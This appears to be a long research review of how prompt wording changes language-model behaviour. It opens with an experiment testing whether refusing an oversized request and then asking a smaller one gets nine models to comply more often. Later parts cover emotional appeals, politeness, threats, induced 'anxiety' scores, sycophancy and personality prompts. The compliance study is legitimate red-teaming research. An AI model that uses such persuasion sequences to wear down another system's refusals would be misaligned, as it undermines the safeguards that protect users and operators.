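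The model's own reply to the opening message stayed in the conversation. Jordan ran each of the 60 questions ten times per condition on each model, so every percentage is based on 600 conversations. Adding questions improved precision more than adding repeats. For Claude Opus 5, going from ten questions to 60 narrowed the margin of error from 19.4 points to 8.7, while going from one repeat to ten narrowed it only from 12.9 to 8.6.

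Requiring both model judges to agree makes little difference for eight of the nine models, because the judges disagreed on at most 3.3% of replies in any condition Jordan checked. On Gemini 3 Flash, they disagreed on 20 to 29%. Depending on which judge was right each time, the true effect on that model could be anywhere from −27 to +18 points, so its direction is unknown.

The effect of the technique is the mean difference per question,

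Δ = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ,related − pᵢ,direct), with n = 60

where pᵢ is the share of the ten conversations in which the model answered question i. If a model answers a question in two of ten direct conversations and in seven of ten after refusing the larger version, that question contributes +50 points. Comparing each question with itself means that an unusually touchy one can't distort the result by being harder than the others. It also allows a simple significance test. If the earlier refusal made no difference, each question's plus or minus sign would be a matter of luck, so one can work out how often randomly flipped signs would produce an average as large as the real one.

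### The reversal

| Model | Direct request | Harmless question first | Related refusal first | Effect of the technique (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) |
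| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) |

Four models became more willing to answer after refusing the larger request, three became less willing, and two showed no clear change. The seven clear effects remain significant after correction for testing nine models.

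Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the direct request about equally often, so different starting points can't explain why Opus 5 then more than doubled its rate while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped answering. The two models also diverged on the same questions. On 29 of the 60, Opus 5's rate rose while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell, and no question produced the opposite pattern. The result for GPT-5.6 sol is less certain. It answered 26 of the questions every time when asked directly, so its rate on those could not rise. On the other 34 its rate fell by 13.5 points, but the drop was just short of significance in a stricter check that used one set of conversations to pick out the 26 and another to measure the baseline.

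Jordan describes the split as one between companies and model families. The four models that gained are all from Anthropic, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 lost 16 points, while its Opus 4.5 gained almost 26. Size doesn't explain the split either, since the largest models from OpenAI and Google also lost ground. Nine models from three companies are too few to show which difference in training or design is responsible.

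The gain on Opus 5 is also hard to interpret, because the model cleanly refused the oversized request in only 57.5% of conversations. In many of the others it gave part of the ranking, and sometimes all of it, so answering the smaller question afterwards was hardly a reversal. Opus 5 answered the smaller question 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time after any other kind of reply.

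Among conversations with clean refusals, a question-by-question comparison shows a gain of 33.7 points, or 27.0 if every conversation counts equally. Both figures exceed the 13-point difference between 42.3% and the direct rate of 29.3%, because clean refusals cluster on the questions that Opus 5 is least willing to answer anyway. The 27.0-point gain implies that the direct rate for those questions was only about 15%. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it selects conversations by something the model did after the experiment began.

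### How the comparison decides the result

Suppose a researcher had left out the direct request and compared the technique only with the harmless opening question. This would seem a sensible control, because both conversations then have an earlier exchange on the same subject. For GPT-5.6 sol the comparison gives

43.3 − 41.0 = +2.3 points

and the technique appears to help slightly. Against the direct request it gives

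43.3 − 58.8 = −15.5 points.

The whole 17.8-point discrepancy comes from the harmless control question, which by itself lowered compliance from 58.8% to 41.0%. Using the lower figure as the baseline makes a drop in compliance look like an increase.

This would have happened with all nine models. The harmless question lowered compliance on every one, and compliance was higher with the technique than with the question, by 1.0 point on Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 55.0 points on Opus 5. The reversal would have disappeared, and the researcher could have reported that language models respond to the technique just as people do.

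In experiments on people, the choice of control group rarely changes the conclusion. Genschow and colleagues used two control groups, one that heard only the target request and one that heard another small request before it. People who had refused the extreme request complied with the target request more often than either group.

It isn't clear why asking a harmless question first makes a model less forthcoming. Perhaps a neutral, factual answer sets a tone that an unflattering opinion would break. The effect also doesn't hold for all requests. On refusals taken from public benchmarks, the harmless question made no difference or helped a little. Researchers therefore can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment and have to measure responses to the direct request separately for each set of questions.

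### Having refused, and having refused this

The unrelated refusal separates two things that the technique combines. One is that the model has just refused something. The other is that the new request is a smaller version of what it refused. The effect of the technique is the sum of the two:

(related − direct) = (unrelated − direct) + (related − unrelated)

| Model | Effect of an unrelated refusal | Added when the refusal is related | Sum |
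|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | +21.5 | +38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | +16.3 | +27.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | +22.8 | +16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | +14.7 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | +16.7 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | +8.2 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | −23.8 | +5.8 | −18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | +12.3 | −18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | +0.7 | −25.2 |

The sums differ slightly from the effects in the earlier table, evidently because Jordan reran the direct and related conditions for this comparison. No compliance rate changed by more than about two points between runs.

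The related refusal did better than the unrelated one on all nine models, and the difference was significant on all but GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Gemini the difference was only six answers in 600 conversations against two, so it adds little to the claim that the pattern is universal. On Haiku 4.5 the technique reduced answers overall, but a related refusal still had a large benefit over an unrelated one. The unrelated refusal almost stopped the model from answering, and the answer rate was 12 points higher with the related one.

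Jordan calls the added part a premium for the concession. Part of it may instead be a loss caused by changing the subject, because the unrelated refusal is on a different topic as well as involving no concession. The experiment didn't include a harmless question on an unrelated topic, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### Refusals from public benchmarks

The 60 questions are all of one type, so Jordan also tried the technique on prompts from ten public collections that researchers use to study refusals. Six of the models received 7,664 of these prompts. For each model, Jordan kept only the prompts it sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and left out the collections of plainly harmful requests. That left nine to 144 prompts per model, each tried once per condition.

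No model gained significantly on these prompts, and the largest gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, lost 13.3 here, but with only 30 prompts the interval runs from −33.3 to 6.7, so the loss is uncertain. In the conversations where the model had actually refused the large request, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 16 points and Gemini 3 Flash lost 28, and both intervals exclude zero. The technique therefore looks like a poor way around safety training. Some refusals also can't be changed by any conversational technique, because they don't come from the model. In the first pass through these collections, about half of Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier that stopped the request.

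In Jordan's view, the two sets differ in what is being requested. The opinion questions call for a judgement, which is only a statement. Of the benchmark requests that the models had refused and the classifying models agreed on, 91.7% were for something a person could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. To test whether this difference matters, Jordan had a model rewrite 265 requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have been answered every time by chance.

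That experiment shows clearly what made the models refuse, but it gives much less evidence about the technique, because the rewritten requests no longer needed any persuasion. In one set of prompts, which models had sorted by type without seeing the outcomes, the technique raised compliance by 20.5 points on requests for explanations or opinions and lowered it by 11.7 points on requests for usable content. But across all 39 sometimes-refused benchmark requests that clearly asked for an explanation or opinion, the gain was 6.4 points and the interval included zero. The kind of request probably affects whether the technique raises or lowers compliance, but the size of the effect is unknown.

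### Staying consistent with a refusal

Jordan explains the pattern by supposing that a model keeps to the policy it has just stated, and that the outcome depends on whether its reason for refusing the large request also applies to the smaller one. A model that declines to rank every advertising agency because no objective ranking exists can still give a single opinion without contradicting itself, since an opinion doesn't have to be objective. But if a model refuses to write ten fake reviews because they would deceive customers, the same reason applies to one fake review, so it would refuse that too.

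The wording of the refusals fits this account. Two coding agents built on a Claude Opus model read one refusal for each of the 60 opinion questions, and agreed that in 53 of them the reason given was that the model lacked the knowledge to judge. Another agent read 20 benchmark refusals and classed all of them as objections to the act itself. Before the main experiment, Jordan had registered a more specific prediction, that on Opus 5 the technique would work on questions refused for lack of knowledge and fail on questions refused as wrong to answer. The 60 questions couldn't be used to test this because the two coders never agreed that a refusal was of the second kind.

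The account also doesn't explain the most striking result, that the technique had opposite effects on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5. Both models received the same oversized requests and the same smaller ones, so moving to a single opinion should have freed both to answer. Jordan therefore adds a second factor, a general reaction to having refused something, which varies between model families. With that addition, the account can fit a gain or a loss on any model, but it can't predict which will occur on a new one.

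The way the refusals end may help explain the difference between models. Opus 5 ended 90.1% of its refusals of the large request by offering to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. Smaller requests that matched such an offer succeeded much more often, but the link disappeared once Jordan controlled for the type of request and whether the model had truly refused. A better test would insert prewritten refusals into the conversation that differ only in the offer or the stated reason, and follow each with the same question.

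### Do models respond as people do?

Asking for too much first has worked on people in two countries, 45 years apart, but it clearly raised compliance on only four of nine models. Meincke and colleagues hold that models respond to social persuasion as humans do. If that were a general rule, the technique should at least push most models in the same direction. A researcher who tested only Opus 5 would have found a bigger effect than Cialdini did, while one who tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro would have found that the technique fails badly. GPT-5 mini barely reacted, although the commitment treatment in the Wharton study had doubled its compliance.

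This is strong evidence against assuming that a technique will carry over from people to models. It is weaker evidence that the models behaved in an inhuman way, because no people took part in Jordan's experiment. The reviews of human studies find that the technique depends on the request serving a good cause. Naming the worst advertising agency doesn't serve one, so people might not have reacted to these questions either. Human experiments have also found that an excessive or illegitimate opening request can backfire. Jordan says that the losses occurred without such openings, but a demand to call everyone who disagrees a fool or brainwashed seems a plausible example.

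An average over people also hides differences between them. Each student in the 1975 experiment heard the requests only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the technique would have made some of them less willing to agree. Jordan could measure each model hundreds of times in each condition, which is closer to studying nine individuals than to sampling a population, and opposite reactions among nine individuals would be unsurprising. These differences matter to anyone who wants to use a model as a stand-in for people in a social simulation, because the choice of model would determine whether the simulated technique works.

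One human finding also appeared in the models. Cialdini's original controls indicated that the second request has to be a concession from the first, and all nine models complied more often after refusing a related request than after refusing an unrelated one, however slightly. Another human finding, that it matters who benefits from the request, did not appear in a preliminary check that measured refusals without the technique. Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of requests worded to benefit others and 76.5% of the same requests worded to benefit the user. Some of the human pattern seems to carry over, but too weakly to predict how a given model will react.

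### Repeating the test on models that change

Jordan, the study's only author, also did the human check of the judges' labels, and the main result depends on a single family of questions in English. GPT-5.6 sol wrote 54 of the 60 questions and Opus 5 wrote the other six. Jordan kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four direct attempts, so the set reflects the limits of what one model will answer. Jordan measured the direct rates again in the experiment, which prevents the selection from inflating the gain on Opus 5. The study doesn't show whether the technique would do better or worse on questions chosen at the limits of what Gemini or GPT will answer.

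The models may also change. Of the nine model names Jordan used, only GPT-5 mini's referred to a dated snapshot. The company behind any of the other eight can change the model without telling anyone. Genschow and colleagues could repeat a 1975 experiment on new students because the theory concerned people in general. But if someone repeats Jordan's test next year and finds no gain on Opus 5, they won't know whether the original result was a fluke or the model has changed.

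The technique's effect can differ a good deal between successive versions of a model. It gained 25.8 points on Opus 4.5, 13.7 on the later Opus 4.8 and 36.5 on Opus 5. Models from different companies can also move in opposite directions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models' willingness to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, an improvement on earlier versions, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A general claim about language models from the year before would have needed a separate correction for each company.

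Jordan plans to release the questions, the judged outcomes and the code, which will let other researchers check the analysis and run the same test on later models. But those researchers won't be able to rerun it on the August 2026 versions once the companies have replaced them. Dated snapshots help as long as the company keeps serving them. Open-weight models avoid the problem because researchers can keep the files.

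## Emotional appeals, politeness, payments and threats in ordinary tasks

Users have tried telling models that a task matters, thanking them, offering them money and threatening them. A model has no reason to refuse an ordinary question about chemistry or arithmetic, so such wording can only help by improving the answer. Experiments since 2023 show that it can change the answer to a single question, or the length and warmth of a reply, but it has had little effect on average accuracy.

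### Eleven encouraging sentences

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 sentences to add after an ordinary prompt and called the method EmotionPrompt. One was "This is very important to my career." Others expressed confidence in the model or urged it to take another look. The sentences drew on psychological theories about how people monitor themselves, gain confidence and manage their emotions.

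"Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli" tested emotional prompts on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4. The tests used 24 fairly simple tasks from a collection called Instruction Induction and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench, and the paper reported relative improvements of 8% on the first set and 115% on the second. In a separate study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to open-ended tasks, and the emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average.

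The scores behind the two headline figures, averaged over the six models, look less impressive. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to a human expert.

| Test | No added sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best of the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
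| Instruction Induction, machine-written prompts | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Both headline figures match averages of the relative gains in the last column. The four Instruction Induction gains are 7.0%, 9.2%, 7.4% and 8.4%, which average 8.0%. The two BIG-Bench gains are 17% and 213%, which average 115%. The 213% gain is a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale of 100. The Instruction Induction gain falls to 2.2% when it is calculated from the average of the 11 sentences instead of the best one.

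Picking the best of 11 sentences after seeing the scores produces an apparent gain even if none of them works. If the 11 scores differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3.2 points above the true value on average. A fair test would choose the sentence on one set of questions and score it on another.

Li and colleagues also describe the improvement as consistent across models, but in the first row of the table, the average sentence helped three models and hurt three. Vicuna, an open model, gained 5.7 points, while GPT-4, the strongest of the six, lost 1.8.

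### Politeness and questions that swing both ways

*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested politeness separately, using prompts at eight levels in English, Chinese and Japanese. People rated the politest English prompt 6.80 for politeness and the rudest, which calls the model a "scum bag", 2.00. According to Kumar and Dobariya's summary in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), rude prompts often did worse, but very polite ones did not reliably do better.

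The Wharton group behind the persuasion experiments also ran a test with many more repeats. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question." Each model answered every question 100 times per prompt, for a total of 19,800 answers for each combination of model and prompt.

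Each question was scored against three thresholds: the model had to answer it correctly in all 100 attempts, in at least 90, or in at least 51. Of the six comparisons between "Please" and "I order you", only one was significant. At the 51% threshold, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 6.6 percentage points higher with "Please". GPT-4o's was 4.0 points higher with "I order you" at that threshold, but the difference wasn't significant. An instruction about the format of the answer mattered more. Without it, the share of questions that the models always got right fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, though this difference disappeared at the 51% threshold.

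The effects on single questions were quite different from the average effect. "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues list the ten largest increases and the ten largest decreases. Together, these 20 changes would lower the average over all 198 questions by only 0.4 points.

An invented test with four questions and ten attempts at each shows how this happens.

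| Question | Right with "Please" | Right with "I order you" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | +60 points |
| B | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −60 points |
| C | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| All four | 22 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0 |

Both prompts score 55%. Using "Please" for A and "I order you" for B would get 28 of 40, or 70%. But that requires predicting which prompt suits a question before seeing the answers, and nobody has found a rule for doing this by reading the question.

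Politeness also may not have caused the swings. Kumar and Dobariya cite earlier research in which small changes in format and wording shifted accuracy by up to 76 points on some benchmarks. To attribute a 60-point swing to politeness, researchers would need to test several polite and several rude versions of the same question and find larger differences between the two groups than within them.

### Users who say how they feel

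EmotionPrompt adds a sentence that encourages the model. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the user instead expresses happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before asking the question, in sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess." Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered questions from six benchmarks with and without these sentences, at temperature zero.

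Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. It barely changed on medical exam questions and school arithmetic, and tended to fall slightly on a set of common-sense questions. The effects varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, but no single emotion was best overall, and the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Effects may vary more on SocialIQA because an emotional remark is more likely to be relevant to a question about people than to a sum.

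They also checked whether their sentences were too weak. On the medical questions they compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Accuracy tended to fall only slightly as the wording got stronger. Four graduate students then wrote their own emotional sentences for a sample of the questions, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy was about the same as with the machine-written ones.

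In an extra test on the arithmetic problems, Zhao and colleagues either added an emotional sentence before the question or paraphrased the question to make it emotional. Four models solved about 94 to 95% of the original problems. Across the 24 combinations of model and emotion, the added sentence changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +0.5 points. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy in all 24, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The test had no unemotional paraphrase for comparison, so rewording alone may account for the loss.

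As in the invented example, a small average effect can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Zhao and colleagues therefore built EmotionRL, a small network meant to predict which emotion suits a question. For each training question, they ran the language model with all six emotions and recorded which ones led to a right answer. They then trained the network to favour those emotions by giving each a target weight about 2.7 times that of an emotion that led to a wrong answer. For a new question, the network picks one emotional sentence, and the language model answers once.

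EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks tested, usually by a modest amount. This suggests that the swings are partly predictable. But that average is easy to beat, and the single emotion that did best in training would be a fairer comparison. A network that chose among six unemotional rewordings might do just as well, in which case the gain would have little to do with emotion.

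### Joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how emotional wording affects toxicity and sycophancy as well as accuracy. They started from 17 prompts written by people, rated from 1 to 10 for emotional intensity, and had GPT-4o mini write 415 more. The same model then answered the test questions with and without these prompts added.

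To measure sycophancy, the study had GPT-4o mini judge which of two replies was more positive, the one to the prompt with the emotional addition or the one to the prompt without it. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a higher score means the addition made replies more positive. The ranges below cover feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems.

| Emotion | Accuracy change, human-written / model-written prompts | Toxicity change, relative | Positivity, human-written prompts | Positivity, model-written prompts |
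|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.1 / −0.1 points | −0.1% / −1.9% | 0.40–0.52 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Joy | +1.6 / +0.8 | −0.1% / −1.3% | 0.46–0.61 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Insecurity | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.1% / −1.2% | 0.37–0.43 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Encouragement | +2.0 / +0.5 | −0.1% / −1.3% | 0.39–0.53 | 0.61–0.73 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions make answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic. The evidence for the first two claims is weak. Without any emotional addition, accuracy already ranged from 89% to 93% across the groups of prompts, a larger difference than any emotion produced. Toxicity fell with all four emotions, and most with angry prompts written by the model. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests.

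The positivity scores changed much more, but not always in line with the conclusion. Encouragement written by people scored below 0.5 for both maths and poems. A warmer reply also isn't necessarily sycophantic, because it may be just as accurate. And since GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, the large scores for model-written encouragement may partly reflect that model's own tendencies. The results are broken down by emotion but not by intensity, so they don't show whether fury in a prompt works differently from mild annoyance.

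### Insults, threats and longer answers

Kumar and Dobariya tested seven tones on 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They set each tone with a sentence or two before the question, similar in length across tones, and ran the whole set ten times on each of four models. A system prompt told the models to reason step by step. The two models below differed most in how much their answer length changed.

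| Tone | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, tokens per answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 88.63% | 291 | 86.84% | 1,943 |
| Very polite | 88.47% | 286 | 86.49% | 1,979 |
| Polite | 88.70% | 277 | 87.72% | 2,195 |
| Neutral | 87.84% | 270 | 88.25% | 1,222 |
| Rude | 89.04% | 223 | 85.26% | 1,652 |
| Very rude | 88.16% | 261 | 85.96% | 1,822 |
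| Threatening | 88.72% | 261 | 87.02% | 1,605 |

On GPT-4o, accuracy under the three courteous tones differs by 0.23 points, or little more than one question in 570. All seven tones lie within 1.2 points, whereas the neutral prompt alone varied by 2.3 points from run to run. The effect of tone on accuracy is still statistically significant (p < 0.001), because small differences recurred over the ten runs. But each run used the same 570 questions, so the test doesn't show that rudeness would help GPT-4o on new ones.

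The threat was that after a wrong answer the model's "environment will be wiped and permanently terminated." Compared with the neutral prompt, it raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GPT-4o and 0.5 on GPT-5 nano, and lowered it by 1.6 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.2 on Flash Lite. These mixed results give no reason to threaten a model, though they cover only one wording of one threat. None of the experiments described here included an offer of money, so they can't show whether promising a tip works better.

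Answer length changed much more than accuracy. The shortest average length was 13% below the longest on GPT-5 nano, about 23% below on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% below on Flash Lite. Since providers charge by the token, changing the tone can change the bill considerably. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts produced longer answers, the opposite of the GPT-4o pattern here. It estimates that switching all prompts from polite to impolite would increase revenue by $369,000 a day.

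Instructions to be brief, rather than tone, may have shortened the answers in the seven-tone experiment. The rude prompt told the model not to give "any extra text", the very rude one banned "useless commentary", the threatening one demanded an instant answer, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. On three of the four models, all four of these prompts produced shorter answers than any of the three courteous ones. A cleaner test would compare a rude prompt with a polite one that contains the same request for brevity.

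Length can in turn affect accuracy. Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly with the neutral prompt but incorrectly with the rude one. Its total number of correct answers fell by only 17, so about eight other questions must have changed from wrong to right. On roughly 20 of the 25, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. On one physics question, it wrote 435 tokens after the rude prompt and applied a standard formula that didn't fit. After the neutral prompt, it wrote 10,358 tokens and worked out the right answer.

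### Why a refusal can move further than a test score

The persuasion experiments changed compliance by tens of points, while tone rarely changes test accuracy by more than two or three. Part of the reason is how close the model already is to 0% or 100%. Suppose that a certain wording always adds the same amount δ to the log-odds of a given reply. If the reply's probability was p before, it becomes p′, where

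log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + δ

and for a small δ the change is roughly p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.5, a probability of 50% rises to 62%, but 95% rises only to 97%, and 99% to 99.4%. The same push therefore has about six times as much effect in the middle as it does at 95%.

An emotional appeal can add at most five percentage points to the score of a model that already solves 95% of arithmetic problems. It has more room to change the response when a model is close to the line between refusing and complying, because the model can write either reply and a small push may decide between them. The effect shrinks once the model almost always complies. Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, found that GPT-3.5 granted 94% of polite, 77% of neutral and 28% of impolite requests for false content under one system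 prompt. Under another that called the model helpful, the rates were 96%, 96% and 94%.

High baseline scores can't explain every null result. GPT-4o got a majority of attempts right on fewer than half of the GPQA questions, so there was plenty of room for "Please" to help. But a model can average 50% by always getting half the questions right and the other half wrong, with none that it gets right only some of the time. Encouragement also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Where GPT-4o was unsure, the wording shifted its answers substantially, but about as often towards the wrong option as the right one.

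### Anxiety on a questionnaire

A questionnaire about feelings has no correct answers, so the text before it can change the score more easily. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave 12 models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. They kept the six whose answers stayed fairly stable when the items were reworded or the options reordered. All six scored higher after reading a short text about something frightening than after reading one about a neutral fact.

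They then gave the models questions that invite prejudice. One describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. In a regression that held the questionnaire score constant, a frightening text before the question multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9, and a neutral text multiplied them by about 2.0. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with slightly more bias, except on GPT-4 and Claude 1. Having any text before the question seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the text was frightening.

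Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tried to bring the anxiety score back down. They used a different questionnaire, the state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Its 20 statements, such as "I am tense", give a total from 20 to 80. In people, 20 to 37 counts as little or no anxiety and 45 or more as high. GPT-4 rated each statement in a separate prompt. In some conditions it first read a story of about 300 words told by someone who had been through a traumatic event.

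GPT-4 averaged 30.8 without a story and 67.8 after one. Averages for individual stories ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a mindfulness exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4. This varied with the wording of the exercise, from 35.6 for a version that GPT had written for chatbots to 54 for one set in a winter landscape. Neutral text reportedly lowered the score less than any of the exercises did.

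These scores show that the text before a questionnaire can greatly change the answers. They don't show whether the model has anything like anxiety, because a model that merely continued the text in a plausible way would give the same answers. A person who has just described an ambush would probably agree with "I am tense", and the training data contain many accounts of how frightened people feel and how relaxation helps. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the score.

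*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) tested this alternative by showing the stories and exercises to models from Anthropic, Google and Meta and asking what a person would score after reading them. All three predicted the direction and approximate size of the rise and the fall. The published result is therefore what one would expect from knowing how people respond to such texts. This doesn't rule out an anxiety-like state, since a model that had one might give the same answers.

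The rise and fall seem robust, because Schulz and Scheuber found both in new runs on four models. The original study had also reported a fall after its neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this did not recur. After the relaxation exercises, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by more than any of the forecasts. Schulz and Scheuber consider this a reason to examine that model's internals, but not evidence of a state.

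It is even less clear that calming text treats anything. Schulz and Scheuber point to an experiment by Wekenborg and colleagues in which a mindfulness text more than halved models' ratings of their emotions even when nobody had tried to induce an emotion first, so the text probably lowers the ratings whatever came before it. The model's weights also don't change, so any effect of a story disappears in a new conversation that doesn't contain it.

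A model's self-report can also fail to reflect a change inside it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pain state into models with seven or eight billion parameters. In at least 98.7% of trials, the models reported the same category of feeling whether or not the injection was active when they answered, so their answers depended almost entirely on the text.

Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest adding relaxation exercises to conversations to reduce the bias that anxious prompts may cause, but they measured only questionnaire scores. To test this, researchers would need to give the model a behavioural task, such as the questions about the grandfather and his phone, under three conditions: after a distressing story alone, after the story and an exercise, and after the story and a neutral text of the same length. If the exercise reduced biased answers more than the neutral text did,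 it would be useful whether or not the model had ever been anxious.

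## Personality descriptions: what models say about themselves and what they do

A prompt that tells a model what personality it has can also supply the answers to the questionnaire used to measure the prompt's effect. Giving a model a frightening story raises the same problem. Experiments since 2023 show that a few adjectives can move questionnaire scores across most of the scale. These descriptions have had much less effect on how models gamble or whether they give in to a user, and concrete instructions about the task have changed those behaviors more.

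### Building a personality from adjectives

A typical personality prompt lists several adjectives for one of the Big Five traits. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), for example, uses "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic" for high extraversion. The method relies on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that ordinary language has words for the most important differences in personality.

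In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) built a nine-level scale from personality adjectives. They expanded the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", to 104 adjectives. They then added "a bit", "very" or "extremely" to create levels from "extremely silent" through a neutral midpoint to "extremely talkative".

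The researchers first had to find out whether a questionnaire measures anything in a language model. They gave 18 models two personality questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. They put each statement in a separate prompt, so no answer could influence the next, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings. To get varied answers from one model, they combined 50 short self-descriptions ("My favorite holiday is Halloween"), five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the rating scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

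A scale is reliable if its items rise and fall together. One measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_T²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents and σ_T² is the variance of the total score. If ten items each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 0. If they move in perfect step, the total has a variance of 100 and alpha is 1.

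A valid scale must also relate to other measurements as expected. Extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with extraversion on another and much less with agreeableness. Extraversion should also correlate with good moods, as it does in people.

Models that had only learned to predict text failed these tests. For Google's PaLM 62B, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, and matching scales on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.05. Flan-PaLM 62B, a version trained to follow instructions, had reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s and a correlation of 0.87. The correlation reached 0.90 for the largest Flan-PaLM and GPT-4o. Large instruction-tuned models therefore give consistent answers. This might be because they have stable tendencies or because they have learned which statements usually go together, and these tests can't show which.

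### Setting the score

The adjectives controlled the scores well. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4.00 in Flan-PaLM 540B, and by only 0.78 points in Mistral 7B Instruct. Prompts that set all five traits at once gave less control, but each trait's score still moved by at least 2.5 points on average in GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B.

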